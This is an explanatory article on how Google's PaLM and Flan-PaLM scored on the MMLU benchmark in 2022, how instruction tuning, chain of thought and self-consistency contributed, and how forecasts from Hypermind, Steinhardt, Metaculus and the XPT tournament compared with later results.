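# PaLM, Flan-PaLM and the MMLU forecasts of 2021 and 2022

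## The MMLU exam and how PaLM and Flan-PaLM scored on it

PaLM is a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Google published it in April 2022, and it scored 69.3% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That October, Google published Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM given a short round of further training, which scored 75.2%. These scores are still of interest because paid forecasters asked by a research group in 2021 had expected much slower progress.

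How surprising the scores should be depends partly on the exam's questions and partly on how Google got from PaLM's 69.3 to Flan-PaLM's 75.2, which took a good deal more than extra training.

### What the exam asks

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the MMLU exam in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to succeed tests that had become too easy for language models, in some cases within a year of release. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test itself uses 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 per subject, and the rest serve as worked examples or are used to adjust settings beforehand. The designers expected the exam to be "an enduring and informative goalpost",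 and they did not know whether making models bigger would be enough to master it.

One of the mathematics questions uses invented units. If four daps equal seven yaps, and five yaps equal three baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. Since 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps, the answer is C. Questions in most subjects are very different. For example, one in professional medicine describes a thyroid operation and the patient's blood values afterwards, then asks which damaged vessel explains those values.

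The tester gives the model a prompt that opens with a line naming the subject, continues with five solved questions from that subject, and ends with the real question and the word "Answer:". This is the 5-shot format. The solved questions are only text in the prompt and do not change the model itself. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. If these are 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20, the model's answer is C. A correct answer earns the same credit with a probability of 0.45 as with 0.99. The model writes no working in this format, so it has to do any conversion of baps into yaps within a single prediction.

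Guessing gives 25% on MMLU. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had no special training in the subjects, got 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of test takers at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess where no such figure existed. The estimate therefore represents a different specialist for each subject, and probably no single person would come near it. It is also an imprecise standard for models, since it is partly guesswork and some of the exam's questions contain errors.

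### Scores from GPT-3 to U-PaLM

When the exam appeared, the best-known large model was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It scored 43.9%, while its smaller versions, up to 13 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. The full model's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. Two models from DeepMind, Google's sister company, followed: Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla in March 2022. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists the 5-shot scores of all these models alongside those of PaLM and U-PaLM, the paper's own variant of PaLM.

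| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (ZFLOPs) | MMLU, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 315 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 504 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 588 | 67.6% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2,527 | 69.3% |
| U-PaLM | 540 billion | 781 billion | 2,530 | 70.7% |

A token is a word or word fragment, and a ZFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The compute column uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND. For PaLM, 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion gives 2,527 ZFLOPs. The GPT-3 entry uses the same rule.

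Chinchilla outscored Gopher on MMLU with roughly the same training compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made Chinchilla a quarter of Gopher's size and trained it on more than four times as much text. Their results table gives Chinchilla 67.6%, which is 7.6 points above Gopher, though their abstract gives 67.5%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

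PaLM then used 4.3 times Chinchilla's compute but scored only 1.7 points higher. The likely reason is that Google used the compute to make the model larger and left it badly undertrained. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on about 11 trillion tokens. PaLM was trained on 780 billion, or 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. However, the two models were also trained on different collections of text, which may account for some of the difference in their scores.

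Tay and colleagues made U-PaLM by training the finished PaLM for five more days on data it had already seen, this time to fill in missing stretches of text as well as continue it. The extra training took about 2.5 ZFLOPs, a thousandth of the compute for the original run, and added 1.4 points on MMLU. Evidently PaLM could still improve, and more pre-training of the usual kind would have needed more compute for the same gain.

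### How PaLM became Flan-PaLM

Flan-PaLM was made by instruction tuning PaLM, which means training the finished model further on many tasks phrased as instructions. There was already a hint in 2020 that similar training would help on MMLU. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model further trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% and beat GPT-3, which was about 16 times larger.

*Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes Google's version. The researchers started with the already trained PaLM and collected more than 1,800 language tasks; an earlier attempt, on a smaller model, had used 62. They phrased each task as an instruction. For example, a dataset of labelled film reviews became a set of requests to decide whether a review is positive or negative, with the label as the correct answer. Some training examples gave only the instruction,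 and others put a few solved cases before it. Part of the data also included written reasoning before the answer. The researchers then tested the resulting model, Flan-PaLM, on tasks they had left out of the tuning, including MMLU.

The whole procedure took 0.2% of PaLM's pre-training compute, or about 5 ZFLOPs.

The effect of instruction tuning on the score depended heavily on the size of the model. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports scores before and after tuning for three sizes of PaLM, all with direct answers. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 24.3% to 49.3%, the 62-billion version from 55.1% to 59.6%, and the 540-billion version from 71.3% to 73.5%. The smallest model had probably already learned a fair amount of the law, medicine and other material tested, and the brief tuning run mainly taught it how to answer multiple-choice questions. The largest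 model had much less trouble with the format, which would explain why it gained only 2.2 points.

These figures do not exactly match the headline scores. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *UL2*, report the same 73.5% and label it a development score, so it comes from questions outside the 14,079 in the test. The rows can still be usefully compared with each other, but not with the headline 75.2%.

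### Chain of thought and self-consistency

Google got the 75.2% by combining tuning with two techniques used when the model answers, rather than by reading off a single letter. Neither technique changes the model.

Chain of thought means having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding the intermediate steps to the solved examples in the prompt, which the model then imitates. On the question about daps, the model might write that 42 baps are 14 groups of three, which equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps, before giving C. It can use each step it has written to predict what comes next. With eight such examples in the prompt, PaLM set a record on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

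A single chain is fragile, because one slip carries through to the end. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a remedy. Instead of always taking the most probable next word, the tester lets the model choose with some randomness and runs the same question many times. The chains come out different. The tester then throws the reasoning away and keeps the most common final answer. For m chains with final answers a₁ to aₘ, the result is

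â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where the term inside the sum is 1 if chain i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that ten chains on the daps question end like this:

| Final answer | (A) 28 | (B) 21 | (C) 40 | (D) 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The result is C, even though six of the ten chains were wrong. A single chain would have had a 40% chance of being right.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), if a model is right more than half the time on a question, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of chains grows. Even if the model is right only 30% of the time, the vote can still produce the right answer as long as the wrong answers are diverse. Wrong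 answers are less likely to be diverse enough on MMLU than in open-ended arithmetic, because each question has only three wrong options. If 30% of the chains choose the right option but 40% choose the same wrong one, sampling more chains makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

The measured gains vary accordingly. With 40 chains per question, untuned PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. On multiple-choice tests, it gained only 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but 12.5 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. So the gain depends less on the format than on whether working through a question helps to answer it, and MMLU mixes questions where it helps with many that mostly test recall.

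### Where the 5.9 points came from

Flan-PaLM with chain of thought and self-consistency scored 5.9 points above PaLM with direct answers. Two sets of results help to show how much of that gain came from instruction tuning and how much from chain of thought and self-consistency. One is the comparison on development questions in *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*. The other is a table in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) with scores for six medical and biological subjects of MMLU. The averages below weight the six subjects equally.

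| Model and method | All 57 subjects, development questions | Six clinical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, direct answer | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| PaLM, chain of thought | 62.9% | – |
| Flan-PaLM, direct answer | 73.5% | 75.6% |
| Flan-PaLM, chain of thought | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| Flan-PaLM, chain of thought and self-consistency | – | 79.2% |

In the clinical subjects the total gain is 6.1 points, close to the 5.9 on the full exam. Tuning accounts for about 2.5 points of it, and the change from direct answers to a vote over chains for the other 3.6. Much of the gain from tuning comes from one subject, professional medicine, where it added 8.8 points; in the other five it added an average of 1.2. The sample is small, at 1,089 questions, and all of it is medicine or biology. But on the development questions, which cover every subject, tuning raised the score for direct answers by a similar 2.2 points.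 On this evidence, somewhat more than half of the improvement came from how Google questioned the model.

Chain of thought without self-consistency lowered scores on the development questions, by 2.6 points for Flan-PaLM and 8.4 for untuned PaLM. A plausible reason is that factual questions require little reasoning, and each extra sentence is another chance for error. *UL2* reports the same pattern for a much smaller tuned model, with 20 billion parameters: 55.4% with direct answers, 53.9% with chain of thought, and 57.1% with chain of thought and self-consistency.

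Tuning raised PaLM's score by 2.2 points when it answered directly and by 8.0 points when it used chain of thought. Neither table includes untuned PaLM with the vote, so that score can only be guessed. Wang and colleagues did try the combination on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where chain of thought also hurt PaLM. It scored 84.8% directly, 79.1% with chain of thought and 86.3% with self-consistency (the vote). A similar rise of about seven points on MMLU would have brought untuned PaLM from 62.9% to around 70%, roughly its score when answering directly. If that is right, the vote beat direct answering on this exam only because tuning had first improved the written reasoning, and a simple split of the gains into "tuning" and "vote" understates tuning's contribution.

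PaLM took about 1,940 ZFLOPs more to train than Chinchilla and scored 1.7 points higher. The tuning took about 5 ZFLOPs and, together with the new way of answering, added 5.9 points. The tuning was useful only because Google had already used 2,527 ZFLOPs to train PaLM.

Self-consistency also takes extra compute at test time, which the 0.2% does not include. At 40 chains per question, the setting that Wang and colleagues used, the full exam requires about 563,000 solutions. If each solution is 100 tokens long, and running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, generating them all takes roughly 0.06 ZFLOPs. That is trivial for one exam, but the extra compute is significant in everyday use, where every answer requires 40 solutions instead of one. Wang and colleagues suggest using 5 or 10 chains to reduce the compute while keeping most of the gain.

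Google also applied Flan tuning to U-PaLM. The resulting model, Flan-U-PaLM, scored 75.4% with chain of thought and self-consistency, and Wei and Tay announced this score in November 2022 as a new state of the art. The margin over Flan-PaLM is about 28 questions out of 14,079, too few to show that either model was better.

Later comparisons tend to omit these details. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) labels Flan-PaLM's 75.2% only as "5-shot", as it does U-PaLM's 70.7% and GPT-4's 86.4%. It also places Flan-PaLM's score in a column for the best systems "incl. benchmark-specific tuning", although Google had kept MMLU out of the tuning data. U-PaLM picked a letter straight away, whereas Flan-PaLM wrote out many solutions to each question and gave the most common answer, but a reader of the table would assume that both scores came from the same procedure.

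## The forecasts and which of them the scores beat

The forecasts that made these scores look surprising were predictions of the highest MMLU score that anyone would publish by a given date. Forecasters did not have to consider how a model would arrive at its answers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, whose group had helped create MMLU, commissioned the forecasts in August 2021 with money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform where people forecast events for prizes.

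PaLM and Flan-PaLM beat some of Hypermind's forecasts, but two older models had passed the forecasts for June 2022 and June 2023 before Google published PaLM. Newer forecasts were available by the time of Flan-PaLM, and some were well above Flan-PaLM's score.

### The contest and its rules

MMLU was one of four benchmarks in the contest. Another was MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options. The other two tested vision. CIFAR-10 robust accuracy measures how well a system classifies small pictures altered to fool it, and Something Something v2 measures how well it recognises actions in short video clips. For each benchmark, forecasters predicted the state of the art (the best published score) on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two further questions concerned the computing power that countries and organisations would use for AI.

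Each forecast was a probability distribution over possible scores. It had a central estimate, which people usually quote, and a 90% credible interval, the range in which the forecaster put 90% of the probability. Over many questions, about nine results in ten should fall inside such intervals. Forecasting platforms of this kind typically pay by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn the most on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

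Each question carried $5,000 in prizes over the four years. The total for all six questions rose from $3,000 in the 2022 round to $12,000 in the 2025 round. If Hypermind divided the money evenly, the MMLU question for 2022 was worth about $500. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, but Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he came 70th out of 146 in the 2022 round. The higher number may include people who answered only some of the questions.

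Metaculus, a public forecasting platform that combines its users' probability estimates, later reused the contest's MMLU rules in its own question, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. The rules excluded any model trained specifically on MMLU data. Flan-PaLM met this condition because Google had left MMLU out of the tuning tasks. The score had to appear in a published paper or come through a company's official channels, but the company did not have to release the model. In doubtful cases the organisers would go by a public leaderboard of MMLU results.

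### What the forecasters of 2021 expected

When the contest opened, the best MMLU score was just under 50%. The central estimate of the 2021 Hypermind forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024), an essay that compares the forecasts with later results, gives the estimate for June 2024 as 68%. That figure may be a point off, since the essay also gives the 2024 MATH forecast as 32%, while Steinhardt gave it as 31%.

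The crowd expected a gain of seven or eight points in the first year, then about six, then about five. Even that pace was faster than Steinhardt had thought likely.

Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, about three months after the forecasters had finished, and passed their estimate for June 2022. In March 2022 Chinchilla passed the estimate for June 2023, fifteen months early, as Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out when they published it. In April, PaLM passed the estimate for June 2024 by about a point, more than two years early. If that estimate was 67% rather than 68%, Chinchilla had already passed it.

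Steinhardt resolved the June 2022 question at 67.5%, which was Chinchilla's score, although PaLM, which Google had published in April, had scored 69.3%. He did not explain the choice, but the likely reason is that the leaderboard in July 2022 had Chinchilla at the top and no entry for PaLM. The choice made little difference, because 67.5% was already 10.4 points above the central estimate and outside the crowd's 90% credible interval, though Hypermind's interface limited how wide an interval people could enter.

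### The newer forecasts for June 2023

By the time Flan-PaLM came out in October 2022, forecasters had seen Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, so the estimate of 63.4% for June 2023 was out of date.

Hypermind's new forecast for that date had a median of 72.5% in July 2022, meaning that the forecasters thought the actual score was equally likely to be higher or lower. Steinhardt registered his own forecast on 17 July, with a median of 82%, and published his reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). He found the Metaculus forecast so similar to his own that he didn't adjust further towards it. According to a reader's comment under his post, the Metaculus median was 83%.

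Flan-PaLM's 75.2% was 2.7 points above Hypermind's July median and about 7 points below the other two forecasts. Flan-PaLM probably would not have beaten Hypermind's median without self-consistency. Tuning alone added 2.2 to 2.5 points, which would have brought PaLM to a little under 72%, just short of the median.

For each forecast, the table lists the first model to exceed it and the best score at the deadline. The later rows include GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

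| Forecast | Made in | Forecast for | Central estimate | First model above it | Best score at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | Gopher, 60.0% (Dec 2021) | 67.5% (as resolved) |
| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | June 2023 | 63.4% | Chinchilla, 67.5% (Mar 2022) | 86.4% |
| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | June 2024 | about 68% | PaLM, 69.3% (Apr 2022) | 90.0% |
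| Hypermind | July 2022 | June 2023 | 72.5% | Flan-PaLM, 75.2% (Oct 2022) | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | June 2023 | 82% | GPT-4, 86.4% (Mar 2023) | 86.4% |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2023 | about 83% | GPT-4, 86.4% (Mar 2023) | 86.4% |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2024 | 88% | Gemini Ultra, 90.0% | 90.0% |

The Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecasts were wrong by years. The 2022 forecasters disagreed widely, although they all had the same published results.

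### How Steinhardt arrived at 82%

Steinhardt's forecast came from a one-hour meeting with his research group. They looked up past results, made first estimates, then discussed and revised them. His published reasoning shows how someone could reach a forecast well above Hypermind's median using only information available in July 2022.

He began with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical and technical text and had published on 30 June. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at the science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects in MMLU, which make up 19 of the 57. It scored 75.0% on them when it took a majority vote over many solutions, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A single model with Minerva's results in those 19 subjects and Chinchilla's in the other 38 would gain

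(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

over Chinchilla's 67.5%, for a total of 74.2%. More than half of this gain came from the vote. Without it Minerva scored 63.9% on the same subjects, and the calculation gives only 3.0 points.

No such model existed. Chinchilla belonged to DeepMind and Minerva to Google, so at least one of the labs would have had to train a new model. Steinhardt put the probability of that at about 65%, but he still treated 74.2% as roughly the level the field had already reached.

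He could have reached a similar figure with Google's models alone. PaLM scored 58.7% on the 19 subjects and 69.3% overall. Replacing PaLM's results on those subjects with Minerva's 75.0% adds (75.0 − 58.7) × 19/57 = 5.4 points and gives 74.7%. Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% in October, very close to this, though Google used a different method.

Steinhardt built on the 74.2% figure in two ways. In one, he added a total of 5 points for improvements that researchers could plausibly make within a year, such as giving models calculators, improving their written reasoning and letting them look up facts. That brought his estimate to 79.2%.

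The other was to extend the trend. Here the answer depended on the period he chose. Chinchilla had gained 7.5 points on Gopher in less than four months, whereas Gopher had taken seventeen months to gain 16.1 points on GPT-3. Steinhardt settled on 1.2 points a month, which is also the average over the whole period from GPT-3 to Chinchilla (23.6 points in twenty months). Progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after large early gains, so he assumed that MMLU scores would now rise 75% as fast:

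1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points in a year.

Added to 74.2%, this gives 85%. With no slowdown at all it would be about 89%.

If Steinhardt had started from the actual record of 67.5%, the same slowed trend would have given 78.3%. That starting point is defensible, because part of the ordinary progress in the record comes from laboratories adopting each other's improvements. Starting from the combination of Minerva and Chinchilla and then adding a full year of the trend arguably counts some of that progress twice. Steinhardt's higher figure still turned out to be much closer to the result.

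Weighing the two approaches together, Steinhardt leaned towards 83%. He then allowed for the possibility that nothing much would happen. By his count, six papers since the start of 2019 had introduced language models that set broad new records, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the probability of a year without one is

e^(−1.7) ≈ 0.18.

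In that case he expected the score to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%, so he gave an 18% chance to a score below 74%. His 25th percentile was 77%, his median 82% and his 75th percentile 89%.

Flan-PaLM's 75.2% lies between the 18th and 25th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023, which means he had given nearly an 80% chance that the record would be higher by then. Because eight months remained, the October score could not show that his forecast was too high. To reach his median, the record had to rise another 6.8 points, or about 0.85 a month. He had assumed 0.9 a month, so his forecast was still on course.

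Hypermind's median of 72.5% was harder to defend because it was below what Steinhardt thought a combination of two existing models could achieve. He wrote at the time that it seemed too low, and Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August to read his post and respond.

### GPT-4 and the later results

OpenAI published GPT-4 in March 2023, and its MMLU score of 86.4% was still the best on 30 June. The record had risen 11.2 points in the five months since Flan-PaLM, far faster than the trend Steinhardt had used. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in the plain 5-shot format, without written reasoning or voting among several answers.

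In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reviewed the forecasts. GPT-4's score was at the 66th percentile of his own forecast, so he had given about a one-in-three chance to a result at least that high. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better because its users had expected somewhat faster progress. Hypermind did worst on MMLU, although its forecasters had the advantage of the latest closing date. As in 2022, the result was far outside its distribution.

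Steinhardt also checked whether his reasons had been right. He had predicted that most of the gain would come from general improvements to language models, and he concluded that GPT-4's larger scale was the main source. He had also expected improved written reasoning to help, but it played no part in the winning score. He had slightly underestimated the effect of scale and overestimated the other factors, and the errors partly cancelled out. He acknowledged that two resolved questions, this one and its counterpart on MATH, were little evidence for judging anyone's skill.

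Metaculus deserves credit for its July 2022 forecast rather than its final one. The page for its question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a last median of 86.6%, beside the result of 86.4%, with half of the probability between 85.6% and 87.9%. A range that narrow almost certainly dates from after GPT-4's release, when users only had to guess whether another model would beat it by the deadline. Even then, they left at least a quarter of the probability on scores below GPT-4's, although a record cannot fall.

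That same month, the Metaculus medians were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. The second was above the 89.8% that MMLU's designers had estimated for human experts, so Metaculus users thought it more likely than not that a single model would outscore specialists across the 57 subjects within three years.

*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* lists Gemini Ultra's 90.0% as the best score for June 2024. The Metaculus median from two years earlier was 2 points too low, but by August 2023, when GPT-4 was already known, the median had risen to 90.2%. The 2021 Hypermind estimate for the same date was 22 points too low. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) also underestimated the result, and that the superforecasters among them, generalists with strong track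 records, gave the actual outcome a probability of only 7.2%.

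## The case that forecasters underestimate AI progress

A simple explanation for so many low forecasts is that AI forecasters usually expect too little progress. Steinhardt argued something close to this in July 2022, when the first round of his contest resolved. A year later, Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker known for a 2020 report estimating when very powerful AI will arrive, went further on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that in 2021 most people, including researchers and professional forecasters, were "systematically and severely underestimating progress in language models".

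### Two results above the interval

A result above a forecaster's median is only weak evidence that the forecaster underestimates progress, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should have half of all results land there. A 90% credible interval normally leaves 5% on each side, so about one result in twenty should land above it. Suppose that for forecasters who underestimate progress, 80% of results land above the median and 40% above the interval. A result above the median then favours underestimation over good calibration by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1, while a result above the interval favours it by 40 to 5, or 8 to 1. The 80% and 40% are invented, but other plausible figures give a similar contrast.

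In June 2022 two of the contest's four results landed above the crowd's interval.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | above |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | inside |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | inside |

If the intervals were sound and the four results independent, the chance of two or more falling outside would be

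1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05.

MATH and MMLU scores both rose because large language models were improving quickly, so the two misses are weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress than two independent misses would be.

The crowd underestimated progress on MATH by far more than on MMLU. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the crowd expected it to reach 12.7% by the following June, but it reached 50.3%. That was already within two points of the crowd's forecast for June 2025, 52%, which Steinhardt had found hard to believe when he first saw it.

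The crowd's underestimate on the MATH question was partly an accident of timing. Google published Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, when the previous record was about 7%. Had the paper come out a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people would have concluded that forecasters overestimate AI progress. The crowd's forecast for the following year would still have been too low, since it expected 21% by June 2023 and the record by then was 69.6%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*.

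### Whether other people would have done better

Hypermind's forecasters may have been unskilled or badly paid. Steinhardt could check this for MATH, because he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. Its members used a tool that let them draw any distribution, so Hypermind's limits on the width of a forecast did not affect them.

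Minerva's 50.3% was at around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Because the record score can only rise, Minerva ruled out about three quarters of the group's distribution roughly four years early. This is probably the best evidence in Steinhardt's case, because it addresses objections about the forecasters' pay, skill and software. Lifland, who had forecast on Hypermind, also thought there was a 90% chance that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even if he had been free to choose the shape of his distribution. He was much less sure about his MMLU forecast.

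Steinhardt also argued that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the crowd. The crowd had expected faster progress than he had. He believed that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought the gap was large. He added that when his group released the MATH dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

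The weakness of this claim is that Steinhardt had no preregistered forecasts to test it against, as he acknowledged. In August 2021 he wrote that the crowd's forecasts surprised him, but he did not register his own, and his view of his colleagues was an impression. He challenged researchers to register forecasts for the following year. Cotra looked for other researchers' advance predictions from 2021 and found none, so her argument also depends on Steinhardt's impression on this point.

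Later accounts leave out the hedge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes Steinhardt's experiment as finding that both AI experts and superforecasters "systematically underestimated progress". But Steinhardt explained in 2023 that the experts' "forecasts" he had in mind in 2022 came from hallway conversations.

By then he had partly changed his mind. Experts who gave formal forecasts in 2022 had done better than the superforecasters, and he suggested two reasons. Experts who register a forecast may be better informed than those who don't, and people think harder about a number when there is a small reward for getting it right. That leaves the narrower claim that experts' casual impressions of AI progress were too low.

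### The tournament of 2022

Those formal forecasts came from the XPT, a much bigger exercise than Steinhardt's contest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts in various fields. They worked from June to October 2022, partly in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

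Some of them had been warned. One participant cited Steinhardt's results on MATH and took them as a reason "to not underestimate future progress". As a group, they underestimated it anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts on AI assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
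| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, each figure is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would have had a probability close to zero.

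It is less clear which date the forecasts were for. In a social media post, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) described the benchmark forecasts as being for June 2025, whereas Steinhardt wrote that the tournament asked about 2024 and 2030. The numbers fit 2024 better. In August 2023, Metaculus gave about a 50% chance that the June 2024 MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. Metaculus's median forecast for the record was 90.2%, so that 95th percentile must have been close to 90%. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% would then be very near the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which is consistent with a probability of 7.2%.

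On that reading, the MMLU result was just inside the superforecasters' 90% interval and comfortably inside the experts'. No single benchmark in the table is as bad a miss as Hypermind's in 2022. The trouble is that all four outcomes came out on the same side. For a well-calibrated forecaster, probabilities of this kind should average about 50% over many questions. With four independent questions, the chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% is

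(4 × 0.097)⁴ / 4! ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. For the experts' 24.6%, the same calculation gives 4%. Of course the questions were not independent, because the same few models tend to set records on all of them. If the four outcomes had moved in perfect step, the chances would be 9.7% and 24.6%. The right figures are probably somewhere in between, which makes a fairly good case against the superforecasters and a modest one against the experts.

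There were also few AI experts whose forecasts could be judged. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts between five and nine who answered the tournament's questions about advanced AI.

The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH were worse than their final ones. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had already reached. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters might have run out of time, and the experts might have noticed the Minerva paper sooner.

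The participants were not cautious about technology in general. For example, they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

### Surveys, spending and the forecasts that followed

Cotra also cited two surveys, from 2016 and mid-2022, in which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning experts when AI would reach practical milestones. The 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated overall, though language and programming advanced faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The 2022 answers were less accurate. Experts thought it would be years before AI could write an essay for a high school history class or answer easily searchable questions better than an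 expert. By Cotra's account, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

These surveys help her case because nobody can blame their errors on Hypermind or on multiple-choice questions. But they are harder to score, because someone has to decide whether an essay is good enough.

Cotra also thought forecasters badly underestimated spending on training runs. Both groups in the XPT expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost roughly $100–180 million, while she expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of her post pointed out that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the other participants. If Cotra was right about spending, the discussion made the experts' forecasts worse.

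Cotra predicted that many experts would "soon be surprised yet again". Several later forecasts were indeed too low:

- FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the record in late 2024 was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* was a check on a survey about the end of 2025. As *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% before 2025 had even begun, which was already above the median forecast of people who had answered before its release.
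- On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the median forecast for 2025 was 62% and the result was 82%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, it was 60% against 72.6%. Both figures are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which rates the forecasts as fairly good on the whole.
- In a study of AI and epidemics with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters, most of the experts expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2025 that AI had crossed it early that year.

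Forecasters missed by 20 points on Cybench and 12.6 points on OSWorld, much less than the 37.6 points by which the 2021 crowd missed on MATH. Forecasters also adjusted quickly. Those who answered the FrontierMath question after o3's result gave much higher numbers.

Cotra had been warning for years that forecasters underestimate AI progress, which makes her own forecasts for 2026 an interesting test. In mid-January she chose two tasks in each of five areas (playing games, logistics, video, designing games and mathematics). She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Some people whose views she respected told her she was probably too bullish.

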